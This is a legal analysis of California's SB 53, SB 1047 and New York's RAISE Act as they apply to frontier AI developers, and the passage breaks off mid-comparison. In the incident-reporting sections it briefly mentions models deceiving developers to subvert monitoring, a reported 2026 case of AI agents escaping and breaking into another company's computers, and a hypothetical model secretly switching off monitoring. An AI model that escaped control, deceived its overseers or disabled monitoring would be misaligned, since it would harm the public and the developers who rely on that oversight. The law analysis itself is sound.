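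Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The San Francisco Public Press noted that SB 1047 would have let officials inspect the redacted passages, but SB 53 does not. The attorney general could presumably demand them as evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

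Some of the most serious risks may arise before release, when only the developer's staff use a model. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they give the office another reasonable schedule. The July draft would have made companies publish these assessments, but the final law keeps them confidential.

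None of these duties requires a model to be safe. The legislature acknowledged that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but only in the law's opening findings, which explain its purpose and impose no obligations. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company could discover a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. This is correct unless the company's own framework promises to act.

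### Four ways to break the law

Section 22757.15, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), makes a large frontier developer liable for a civil penalty if it does any of four things:

- fails to publish or send a "compliant document" that the law requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids;
- fails to report an incident as required;
- "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

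The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can be up to $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Unlike SB 1047, the section does not provide for injunctions, damages or punitive damages.

The section does not mention any mental state, so on its face the attorney general does not have to prove that the company knew about the violation, or even that it was careless. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make nerve agents. If a technician tests the wrong version through an understandable slip and the company releases the new model untested, the company has violated its framework, however good its procedures were. A rival whose framework does not mention nerve agents can skip the test without breaking any promise.

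Fault could still affect the size of the penalty. The law does not define "severity", so a judge could reasonably impose a small penalty for the technician's slip and one close to $1 million if an executive had cancelled the test to save time. But a judge might take the word to mean only the consequences of the violation. Like SB 1047, the law does not explain how to count violations, so a company that skips five promised tests before one release may have committed one violation or five.

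What the state must prove depends as much on the wording of a company's framework as on the wording of the statute, so each company has considerable control over its own fault standard. If a company promises to run a particular test, the state only has to show that the company did not run it. If it promises "reasonable" safeguards, the state has to prove that the safeguards were unreasonable, which is much like proving negligence. If it says only that it "aims to" test its models, a breach may be nearly impossible to show.

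SB 53 also does not penalize a disaster as such. A company that kept its promises, told the truth and reported on time would owe nothing under SB 53, even if its model had contributed to a thousand deaths. The victims' families could still sue it for negligence, and the $1 million limit would not apply to their damages. The San Francisco Public Press misunderstood what the penalty is for when it divided the $1 million maximum by 50 casualties and got $20,000 per life.

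### Honest mistakes and false statements

SB 53's ban on false statements is its only rule with a good-faith defense. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not make such a statement about whether they are implementing or following their frameworks. The ban could cover an interview or a blog post, because it is not limited to the documents the law requires. SB 1047 would have banned only misleading statements that already broke another law.

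An exception protects a statement only if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". For example, a chief executive might announce that a new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and turn out to be wrong. If thorough tests had supported the claim, the exception applies. If the executive sincerely believed it but nobody had run any tests, the statement was made in good faith but was probably not reasonable, and the company can owe a penalty. If the executive had seen a test result showing the opposite, the statement was not made in good faith.

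This makes carelessness enough for liability, so the state doesn't have to prove a deliberate lie. The law doesn't specify who must prove that the exception applies, but courts usually put that burden on the party relying on it. That would be the developer here.

The defense covers only statements. It does not excuse a company that misses a reporting deadline through an honest and reasonable mistake, or one that breaks its framework by accident. If a company unknowingly breaks its framework and then assures the public that it is complying, the defense may excuse the assurance but not the breach.

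### Which incidents a developer must report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition includes four kinds of event, and lawmakers narrowed three of them after July.

| Event | Harm required | July 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | No harm required |
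| A catastrophic risk materializes | Some resulting harm, which can be to property alone | Essentially the same |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Property damage was also enough |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the manner of the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | No increase in risk required |

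The committee's July amendments would also have required a developer to report the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which would have warned the state before an accident. Lawmakers removed this requirement from the final law, under which the state mostly finds out after somebody has died or been injured.

The biggest loss is the reporting of stolen weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. In the same article, Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute said that such a theft "should be a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities. Under SB 53, a developer that loses its most dangerous model to a foreign government doesn't have to report the theft until somebody gets hurt. Similarly,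 if a model escapes and breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, the developer doesn't have to report a loss of control unless the escape causes death or injury, though it might have to report the incident as deception.

A developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about a critical safety incident that is imminently likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The theft of a model does not meet the definition of a critical safety incident until it has led to an injury. So if terrorists have stolen a model and are planning an attack, SB 53, read literally, does not oblige the developer to call the police, though a sensible company would do so anyway.

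Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so the duty to report depends on what the developer knows. It is unclear whether the developer must also recognize that the event meets the legal definition. A company that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report, but it may violate SB 53 in another way if its framework promises better monitoring.

The Chamber and its allies complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. The law partly addresses this by requiring only a short, plain description and allowing the developer to amend the report later. Members of the public can also report incidents. All reports are exempt from public records requests, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals every year from 2027.

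### Whistleblowers

Without audits, the state relies heavily on employees to report that a company has broken its framework. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer cannot retaliate against them for giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

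Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and a good-faith belief is enough to make a report. As in SB 1047, they must provide monthly updates and send quarterly reports to directors.

The whistleblower rules are the only part of SB 53 that employees can enforce in court themselves. An employee who sues must show that whistleblowing probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief, such as reinstatement, while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

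The whistleblower protections in the July draft covered all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. In September lawmakers removed the contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this removed protection from outside auditors and from red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, even though these people may be the first to find a dangerous flaw.

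Employees in other jobs have more protection than the definition suggests. The working group had observed that releasing a model in breach of a company's safety policy might be dangerous but legal, and that ordinary whistleblower law might then not cover a report of it. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its framework. A salesperson who learns of a breach can therefore rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking and which SB 53 expressly preserves. The salesperson would have less protection for reporting a danger the framework did not address.

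### How the penalties changed, and when the audits went

FastDemocracy, a legislation tracker, records Assembly amendments to SB 53 on 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September 2025. The July versions did distinguish between states of mind. The 8 July text left the amounts blank but set a higher maximum for "willful or reckless" violations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53* (2025), its July analysis. The committee then replaced this with a scale based on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether the violation endangered anyone:

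| Maximum penalty in the July amendments | No material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | Material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing violation | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $100,000 |
| Knowing violation | $100,000 | $1 million for the first, $10 million for any later one |

On 5 September lawmakers replaced the penalty scale with a single maximum of $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this as a reduction from $10 million and called the new enforcement rules "much more lenient" than those in SB 1047. But the $10 million maximum had applied only to a developer that knowingly endangered people and had done so before. The maximum penalty for a first violation was already $1 million in July.

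The maximum penalty for less serious violations rose. Under the July text, a company that unknowingly published a harmless report late would have risked a $10,000 penalty, or none if it corrected a first violation in time. Under the final law the maximum is $1 million, though a judge should set a much lower amount for something so minor. The Chamber and its allies objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for a 60-day right to correct mistakes, but the final law does not include one.

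The final clause is also easier for the state to use. Under the July scale, the attorney general would have had to prove what a company knew to get more than $100,000. But without the scale, a company that repeatedly and knowingly endangers the public faces the same maximum penalty as one that makes an honest mistake.

The July amendments also included annual independent audits, starting in 2030 to give a market for AI auditors time to develop. An auditor would have checked whether a large developer had substantially complied with its safety protocol, and identified any parts too unclear for compliance to be judged. Lawmakers probably dropped the audits in the amendments that the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved on 29 August. The California Legislature's analysis of the 2 September text does not include them in its description of the bill, and the privacy committee listed their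 removal among the changes made since July.

It is unclear who asked for these changes. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that they came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group. When the newspaper asked who was behind particular edits, his office said it was "unable to answer these questions". The Assembly passed the final bill by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

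### Does the law reward modest promises?

Supporters see SB 53 as a way to make companies honest about safety. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability that the public can monitor and the state can enforce. Before 2026, critics could do little if a company published a safety policy and ignored it, but now the attorney general can sue. In its letter of support, Anthropic argued that without the bill, competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

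There is also a case for disclosure as a first stage of regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait, so a law that produces evidence about AI risks can help them write better rules later. This is a reasonable answer to the uncertainty that troubled opponents of SB 1047, but it depends on the state receiving the evidence, and SB 53's narrow definition of an incident will keep a lot of it inside the companies. Singer, Bateman and colleagues acknowledge that California must do more to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

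Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step, but argues that the law sets no standard for what companies promise. A company could announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. It could also abandon an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version of its framework. The group quotes Newsom's opinion that the bill "does a little, not enough".

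A company that promised nothing would probably not comply with SB 53. The law defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a statement that the company does none of this is arguably not a framework. If so, the attorney general could sue over the lack of a compliant document. But the privacy committee described the duty as explaining "whether and how" a developer deals with the risks, which suggests that "we don't" might be an acceptable answer. Either way, a weak framework that covered all ten matters would comply.

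The objection about abandoned promises is stronger. The company must justify a material change, but the law does not require a good justification or anyone's approval. The company then has 30 days to publish the new version, so the public may meanwhile be relying on a promise the company has already withdrawn.

For example, two companies might release similar models. One has promised to wait for an independent laboratory to finish testing, but the laboratory is late and the company releases its model anyway. The other has promised only to "consider" outside testing, considers it briefly, and decides against it. The first company may owe up to $1 million, while the second owes nothing, even though its model has had less testing. A lawyer concerned only with SB 53 would advise both companies to promise as little as possible.

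Other concerns also influence what companies promise. Large customers may prefer a developer with a serious safety plan, and a court hearing a negligence case could compare a weak framework with those of competitors. The penalty is also too small to be the main influence. One million dollars is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, so few companies would rewrite a framework just to avoid it. For the same reason, a company may decide that breaking an expensive promise is worth the penalty.

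The audits would not have made a company promise more, but they would have helped with vague promises, because an auditor would have had to point out any passage too unclear to check. Without audits, the attorney general has to find violations through journalists, whistleblowers and the companies' own disclosures, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the state to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

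## What did New York pass, and what did the amendments remove?

In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, the New York legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), which barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of disaster, whatever they had promised in a safety plan. The amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 repealed all of the bill's text and replaced it with a version of SB 53 that has a shorter reporting deadline and a supervising office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers.

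### Whom and what the June text covered

The duties applied to "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. As in SB 1047, a frontier model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. Only the final training run counted toward that cost, so trial runs and failed experiments were excluded. Universities were exempt for academic research, and a company that sold all its rights in a model passed the duties to the buyer.

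The June text had no rule on fine-tuning, but it did cover distillation, which means using a large model or its outputs to train a smaller model with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if the computing power cost more than $5 million. This rule mattered more for the leading companies, which would have owed the full duties for smaller versions of their biggest models. It would have missed most low-budget imitators, because a startup that spent $6 million on distillation would not have spent the $100 million that made a company a large developer.

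"Deploying" a model included using it inside the company, except to develop or evaluate it or to comply with the law. A developer that used an unreleased model for work on its accounting software was therefore deploying it.

The text defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, that a developer's model had caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. The drafters seem to have copied this last phrase from California without adjusting it, since New York's penal law defines criminal negligence rather than gross negligence. The two concepts are similar enough that a judge could probably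 have applied the provision anyway.

This definition was narrower than SB 1047's in some respects. The June text would not have covered a gang that used a model's detailed instructions to shut down a power grid, however much damage it did, because humans were directing the attack. The text also had no catch-all for comparable harms.

### The ban on release

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol and put it into effect. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections against critical harm, cybersecurity that accounted for sophisticated attackers, and a detailed testing procedure. It also had to name the senior staff responsible. In testing, the developer had to consider, among other things, whether the model could evade control and whether someone could make it more dangerous by modifying it, running it with more computing power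 or using it to build another frontier model.

The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Either could ask for a fuller copy, from which the developer could remove only what federal law required. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

Under two provisions of the June text, a developer had to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and could not deploy a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The text never used the phrase "reasonable care", so a judge would have had to find the fault standard in the words "appropriate" and "unreasonable", which the text did not define. SB 1047 at least listed four considerations for judging a developer's care.

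*New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. That overstates the power, because the attorney general could only bring a case and a judge would have decided it. But the underlying complaint was fair, because a developer with a finished model would have had to guess which risks both of them would consider unreasonable, with even less guidance than under SB 1047.

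The words "would create" in New York's bill might have helped some developers. If three companies already sold models that gave the same amount of help to someone making a nerve agent, a fourth could have argued that releasing its own model would create very little new risk. SB 1047 left less room for this argument because its ban applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A judge might have been reluctant to accept the argument in New York too, since each of the four companies could have used the others' models to excuse its own release.

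In other ways the June text was much less strict than SB 1047. It imposed no duties before training, and it did not require a means of shutting a model down or a signed statement from a senior officer. It also had no whistleblower protections or punitive damages. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lists an annual independent audit among the Act's duties, but the text that the legislature passed does not require one.

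A supporter's close reading, *RTFB the RAISE Act*, describes the bill as "bending over backwards" to spare companies substantial costs, even if the state enforced it as perversely as it could. That describes the paperwork well but is less accurate about the ban, because keeping a finished model off the market could cost a company far more than any protocol.

### When somebody else does the harm

SB 1047 dealt with misuse by strangers mainly through the word "materially". The June text went further and set three conditions for attributing to a developer a harm that another person had inflicted:

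- the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing the harm about;
- the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities;
- alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

All three conditions had to be met. Suppose a chemist gets a model to plan the production of a nerve agent, and 150 people die. The developer's activities were probably a substantial factor if the model solved a problem the chemist had failed to solve for months, but not if it only tidied up the chemist's notes. The last condition would be met if, for example, a filter that other companies already used would have blocked the requests.

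The foreseeability condition is the hardest to apply because of the word "probable". A developer can foresee that one of its hundreds of millions of users might try to poison people, but it may honestly think a successful attack is unlikely. Suppose its own experts put the chance at 10 percent. By Learned Hand's formula, a 10 percent chance of 150 deaths is an expected loss of 15 lives, and almost any practical safeguard would be worth its cost. But if "probable" means more likely than not, the developer would not have counted as causing the harm.

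This could have considerably weakened the ban on release, because the three conditions were part of the definition of critical harm. On a literal reading, a developer assessing its model could have ignored any misuse that was merely possible, however terrible, and nearly all the disasters these bills are meant to prevent are of that kind. A court might have avoided this result by reading "probable" loosely, or by considering whether it was likely that at least one user would attempt such an attack. The legislature would have done better to leave "probable" out.

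The same conditions would have protected careful developers from the harshest reading of the ban. Under SB 1047, a developer could conceivably have broken the law by releasing a model with a lethal capability that no test could have found. Under New York's bill, harm from someone misusing such a capability would not have been attributed to the developer, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the misuse. The conditions applied only to an "intervening human actor", so they would not have protected the developer of a model that caused a disaster by itself.

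Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, and the bill left other law unchanged, so the conditions would not have applied to a victim's family bringing an ordinary negligence case.

### Knowing falsehoods, incidents and penalties

The June text forbade a large developer to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents it had to produce. No other part of the bill required a particular state of mind. A chief executive who sincerely but carelessly described a protocol as effective would not have broken the rule. The rule also did not cover a deliberate lie about a model's dangers unless the lie concerned one of the required documents.

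Developers had to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours of learning about it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Safety incidents included actual critical harm. They also included the theft, escape or malicious use of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, unauthorized use, and a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested. These other events counted only if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody had to be hurt.

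The penalty could be up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, depending on severity. These limits equal SB 1047's 10 and 30 percent applied to $100 million, the cost of the cheapest model that either bill covered by size. The attorney general could also ask for an injunction or a declaration.

Unlike SB 1047's largest penalty, these penalties did not depend on harm or imminent danger. *RTFB the RAISE Act* points out that the state could have penalized a company for a sufficiently inadequate protocol before any disaster. Anthropic had persuaded California's lawmakers to restrict this power in 2024, and it would have given New York the strongest means of prevention in any of these texts.

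### Why Hochul wanted it rewritten

Hochul gave her reason in the memorandum that accompanied her signature on 19 December 2025. She wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The criticism was reasonable, because the June text banned "unreasonable" risks and required "appropriate" safeguards without explaining either word. But she could have asked for definitions, a list of considerations, or an agency to write the details. Her amendment instead removed the ban. The replacement rules specify which topics a company must write about and by what date, but they define how safe a model has to be no more precisely than the June text did.

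A better reason was consistency between the two states. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the agreement as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" while there was no federal law. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul first proposed replacing the entire bill with California's exact wording, and that the legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in.

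The bill's sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores. Before the bill was rewritten, one of them promised in a New York State Senate release that it would ensure "no one has an incentive to cut corners or put profits over safety". In its release marking the signing in December, the Senate more modestly called the Act "a new floor for AI safety" and presented it as a win against millions of dollars of lobbying by technology companies. That release still described the June text, which the sponsors had by then agreed to replace. The word "floor" overstates what the amended Act does, because each company largely sets its own minimum standard.

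Gounardes seems to have wanted more than the amended law required. In May 2026, less than two months after the amendment became law, he introduced a bill that would make the new office set minimum standards for companies' frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) lists the bill as in a Senate committee. The proposal would bring back the idea of unreasonable risk, but it would largely answer Hochul's objection because an agency would spell out in advance what companies must do.

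Gounardes had also introduced the amendment, on 8 January. The Assembly passed it on 11 March, it reached Hochul on 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March as chapter 96 of the year's laws, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The June text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which by a plain count was 19 March. The clause postponing it to January 2027 had no force until Hochul signed the amendment, so the ban on unreasonable risk was apparently in effect for the eight days in between.

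### What the amendment took out

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the new wording and replaces all of Article 44-B of the General Business Law.

| | June 2025 RAISE text | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates |
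| Smallest disaster covered | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | No rule |
| Harm inflicted by another person | Attributed to the developer on three conditions | No rule |
| False statements | Banned if made knowingly | Banned unless made in good faith and reasonable |
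| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Available for any violation | Not mentioned |

With the change from cost to revenue, a startup that has spent $400 million on training but earns only $50 million a year goes from full coverage under the June text to lighter duties with no penalty attached. But as computing got cheaper, the June text would have excluded more models trained with 10^26 operations, because one trained for $80 million was not a frontier model. The amended Act has no cost threshold, so a high-revenue company cannot avoid it by spending less on training. It can avoid it by distilling a large model into a small one, because the amendment also dropped the $5 million rule. Even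 if the small model has most of the large one's abilities, it is covered only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

The amendments removed both the ban on release and the duty to have appropriate safeguards. The only trace of them is a non-binding remark about "due care" in the opening findings, which New York took from SB 53. A company whose framework does not promise to withhold a dangerous model can therefore release one without breaking the Act, as long as it reports its test results honestly.

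The amendments removed the three conditions on harm by other people along with the ban, and those conditions would matter little in the amended Act. It adopts SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, under which a developer's work need only "materially contribute" to a disaster. This is easier to satisfy than the old conditions, but it mostly determines what a company has to write about and report. The amended Act keeps a related clause under which a large developer may still argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. This would be useful to a company facing a negligence suit, though it could have made the argument there anyway. It would not help much against the Act's own penalties, because a company that reports an incident late is still at fault for the delay even if a terrorist caused the harm.

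Only the rule on false statements became stricter. It now matches SB 53's, so it covers interviews as well as required documents, and a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a false statement it sincerely believed but had not checked. The June text set no penalty for such a statement. However, a company that says nothing about an awkward fact may be better off than before, since the new rule no longer mentions omissions. A court would then have to decide whether the silence made some other statement misleading.

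Dropping the requirement to report stolen models is the most surprising change, because it has little to do with Hochul's complaint. The June definition of an incident was broad, but the theft of model weights is a very specific event. The amendment simply adopted California's narrower list.

### What New York kept or added

The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They also kept the rule that the clock can start before the developer is certain an incident has occurred. Suppose an engineer finds logs showing that a model has secretly switched off the company's monitoring and seriously endangered the public, but managers spend two weeks debating whether this is a critical safety incident. In California they could argue that they had not yet discovered an incident. In New York the clock would start once the company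 learned facts that would justify a reasonable belief that one had occurred, so it would keep running during the debate. A company that carelessly fails to recognize an incident, and so misses the deadline, therefore violates the law. But a company that never looked at its logs would not have to report, because it would not have learned those facts.

The deadline could be difficult for a developer that publishes its weights, because it may learn of an incident involving a copy that others have altered. Hochul's memorandum allows large developers to describe the limits of what they know in such cases, according to another law firm's summary, Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

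Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical. The ten topics are the same, but New York's wording is a little more demanding. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how it approaches each one. The statement "we do not use outside assessors" might barely satisfy California, but it would be harder to call it a detailed description of how the company handles outside assessment.

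The largest addition is a supervisor, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services. DIGIT receives the reports, runs a register of large frontier developers and can write rules. California gives no agency comparable power. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the department may seek a leading role in AI, like the one it has had in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade.

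Before a large frontier developer can build, release or run a frontier model in New York, it must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of DIGIT's costs. This is the only bar on release left in the Act, and it does not depend on how dangerous the model is. The statement names the company, its offices and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50 percent or more. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially.

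The fees cover the office's direct and indirect costs in "pro rata shares", but the Act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. If the office cost $5 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million, equal to the maximum penalty for a first violation.

A company that fails to register, or does not correct false information in its statement, can owe $1,000 a day. DIGIT imposes this penalty itself, after notice and a hearing, and does not have to prove that the company acted knowingly or carelessly. It can also collect an amount equal to any unpaid fees. A year without registration would cost $365,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of even the smallest company that has to register.

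An unregistered company may owe more than these penalties, which the Act makes additional to any others. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to transmit a document the Act requires, and a disclosure statement seems to be such a document. If so, the company could owe up to $1 million on top of the daily penalty, or up to $3 million if it had broken the Act before.

### How far could the new office go?

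DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". It can also consider new requirements to report or publish information if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include providing information about the aftermath of an incident and sending frameworks to the office. The list is not exhaustive, so DIGIT could plausibly require companies to report stolen model weights, which would restore one of the requirements that the amendment removed.

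It is less clear whether a company that ignored such a rule could be penalized. The attorney general can penalize a failure to report an incident as section 1422 requires, but a new duty under the rulemaking section would not obviously qualify. DIGIT would do better to require a written document about each theft, because a missing document would fall under the more general wording about documents "required to be published or transmitted under this article".

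DIGIT would have more trouble imposing safety measures. Hochul said at a press conference in September 2026 that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). But the Act doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, so a rule requiring this would not implement anything in the Act. The power to add requirements wouldn't help, because it covers only reporting and publication. The same is true of a rule that set a minimum level of safety. Gounardes's bill would be unnecessary if the office could already do this.

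### Who enforces what

At that press conference, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at an AI security company. As deputy director, he oversees the Act's rollout. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, which will lead enforcement in court. The unit was still hiring at the time. Its first head is Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the Economic Justice Division. The unit belongs to the same division, according to James's newsletter, *Here’s What My Office Did This Week* (2026). Its lawyers will have to divide their time between frontier AI and other subjects. StateScoop's *New York attorney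 general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists privacy, cybersecurity and digital scams among these, along with laws on chatbots that talk to suicidal users and on AI-generated intimate images.

The two bodies divide the work as follows:

| Duty | Who owes it | Who supervises or receives it | Who can penalize a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and pay a share of the costs | Large frontier developers | DIGIT | DIGIT, and probably the attorney general for a missing statement |
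| Publish and follow a framework | Large frontier developers | DIGIT monitors compliance | Attorney general |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | DIGIT | Attorney general |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers | DIGIT monitors compliance | Attorney general, against large developers only |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | DIGIT | Attorney general, against large developers only |
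| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | No filing required | Attorney general, against large developers only |

Under the June text, developers would have reported incidents to the attorney general's office within 72 hours. Now they report to DIGIT, which must "consider" passing reports on to her but does not have to. The June text would also have given her the right to see the unredacted version of a framework on request, which the Act does not.

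The amended Act also lacks SB 53's protection for employees who report a danger, so workers in New York have to rely on other laws. James has tried to encourage such reports anyway. In September her office publicized an online portal for technology workers who have information about dangerous and possibly illegal AI development, Spangler reported.

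## What would the same failure cost a developer under each text?

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $500 million on computing power, at average cloud prices, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It releases the model in California and New York. Months later, a gang asks the model how to break into the computers that run a California port. The model gives precise instructions that nobody could have found elsewhere, and the gang follows them. Cranes collide and refrigerated cargo spoils, causing $600 million in damage, but nobody is hurt.

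The developer has never broken any of these laws before. There are three versions of what happened before release:

- **The skipped test.** The published safety plan promised to test whether the model could plan or carry out attacks on industrial control systems. The developer did not run the test.
- **The weak plan.** The plan promised only one hour of such testing, and the developer did exactly that.
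- **The lie.** The developer ran a thorough test, and the model proved alarmingly good at planning attacks. The chief executive read the result, released the model and told a newspaper that the test had gone well.

The comparison treats all four texts as if they were in force.

### Does the attack count as a disaster?

The attack counts under SB 1047, which sets the threshold for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure at $500 million and includes attacks for which a model gave precise instructions. The other three texts exclude it because their threshold is $1 billion and because they cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human involvement. The second condition would exclude the attack even if the gang had done $2 billion of damage.

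The texts also measure damage differently. The June 2025 RAISE text counted damages to "rights in money or property", which could include the port's lost income. SB 53, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), counts only damage to or loss of property, as does the amended RAISE Act. SB 1047 did not define damage, but its threshold would have risen with inflation every year from 2026, while the $1 billion thresholds are fixed. At 3 percent inflation, SB 1047's threshold would have passed $600 million in 2032, and the same attack would no longer have reached it.

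Under all four texts, the developer can owe a penalty even if the attack falls short of a full-size disaster. How the attack is classified does affect reporting. SB 1047 would have given the developer 72 hours to report it. The June RAISE text probably would have too, if the gang's use of the model was unauthorized and showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the developer does not have to report it.

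### The skipped test

Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be 10 percent of $500 million, or $50 million, which is 2.5 percent of the developer's revenue. California's attorney general would not have to prove carelessness, because the bill required the developer to implement its protocol as written. But the percentage penalty would apply only if the violation caused harm or an imminent danger. The state would therefore have to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. If the test would have missed the problem, the state might get only an injunction and its legal fees.

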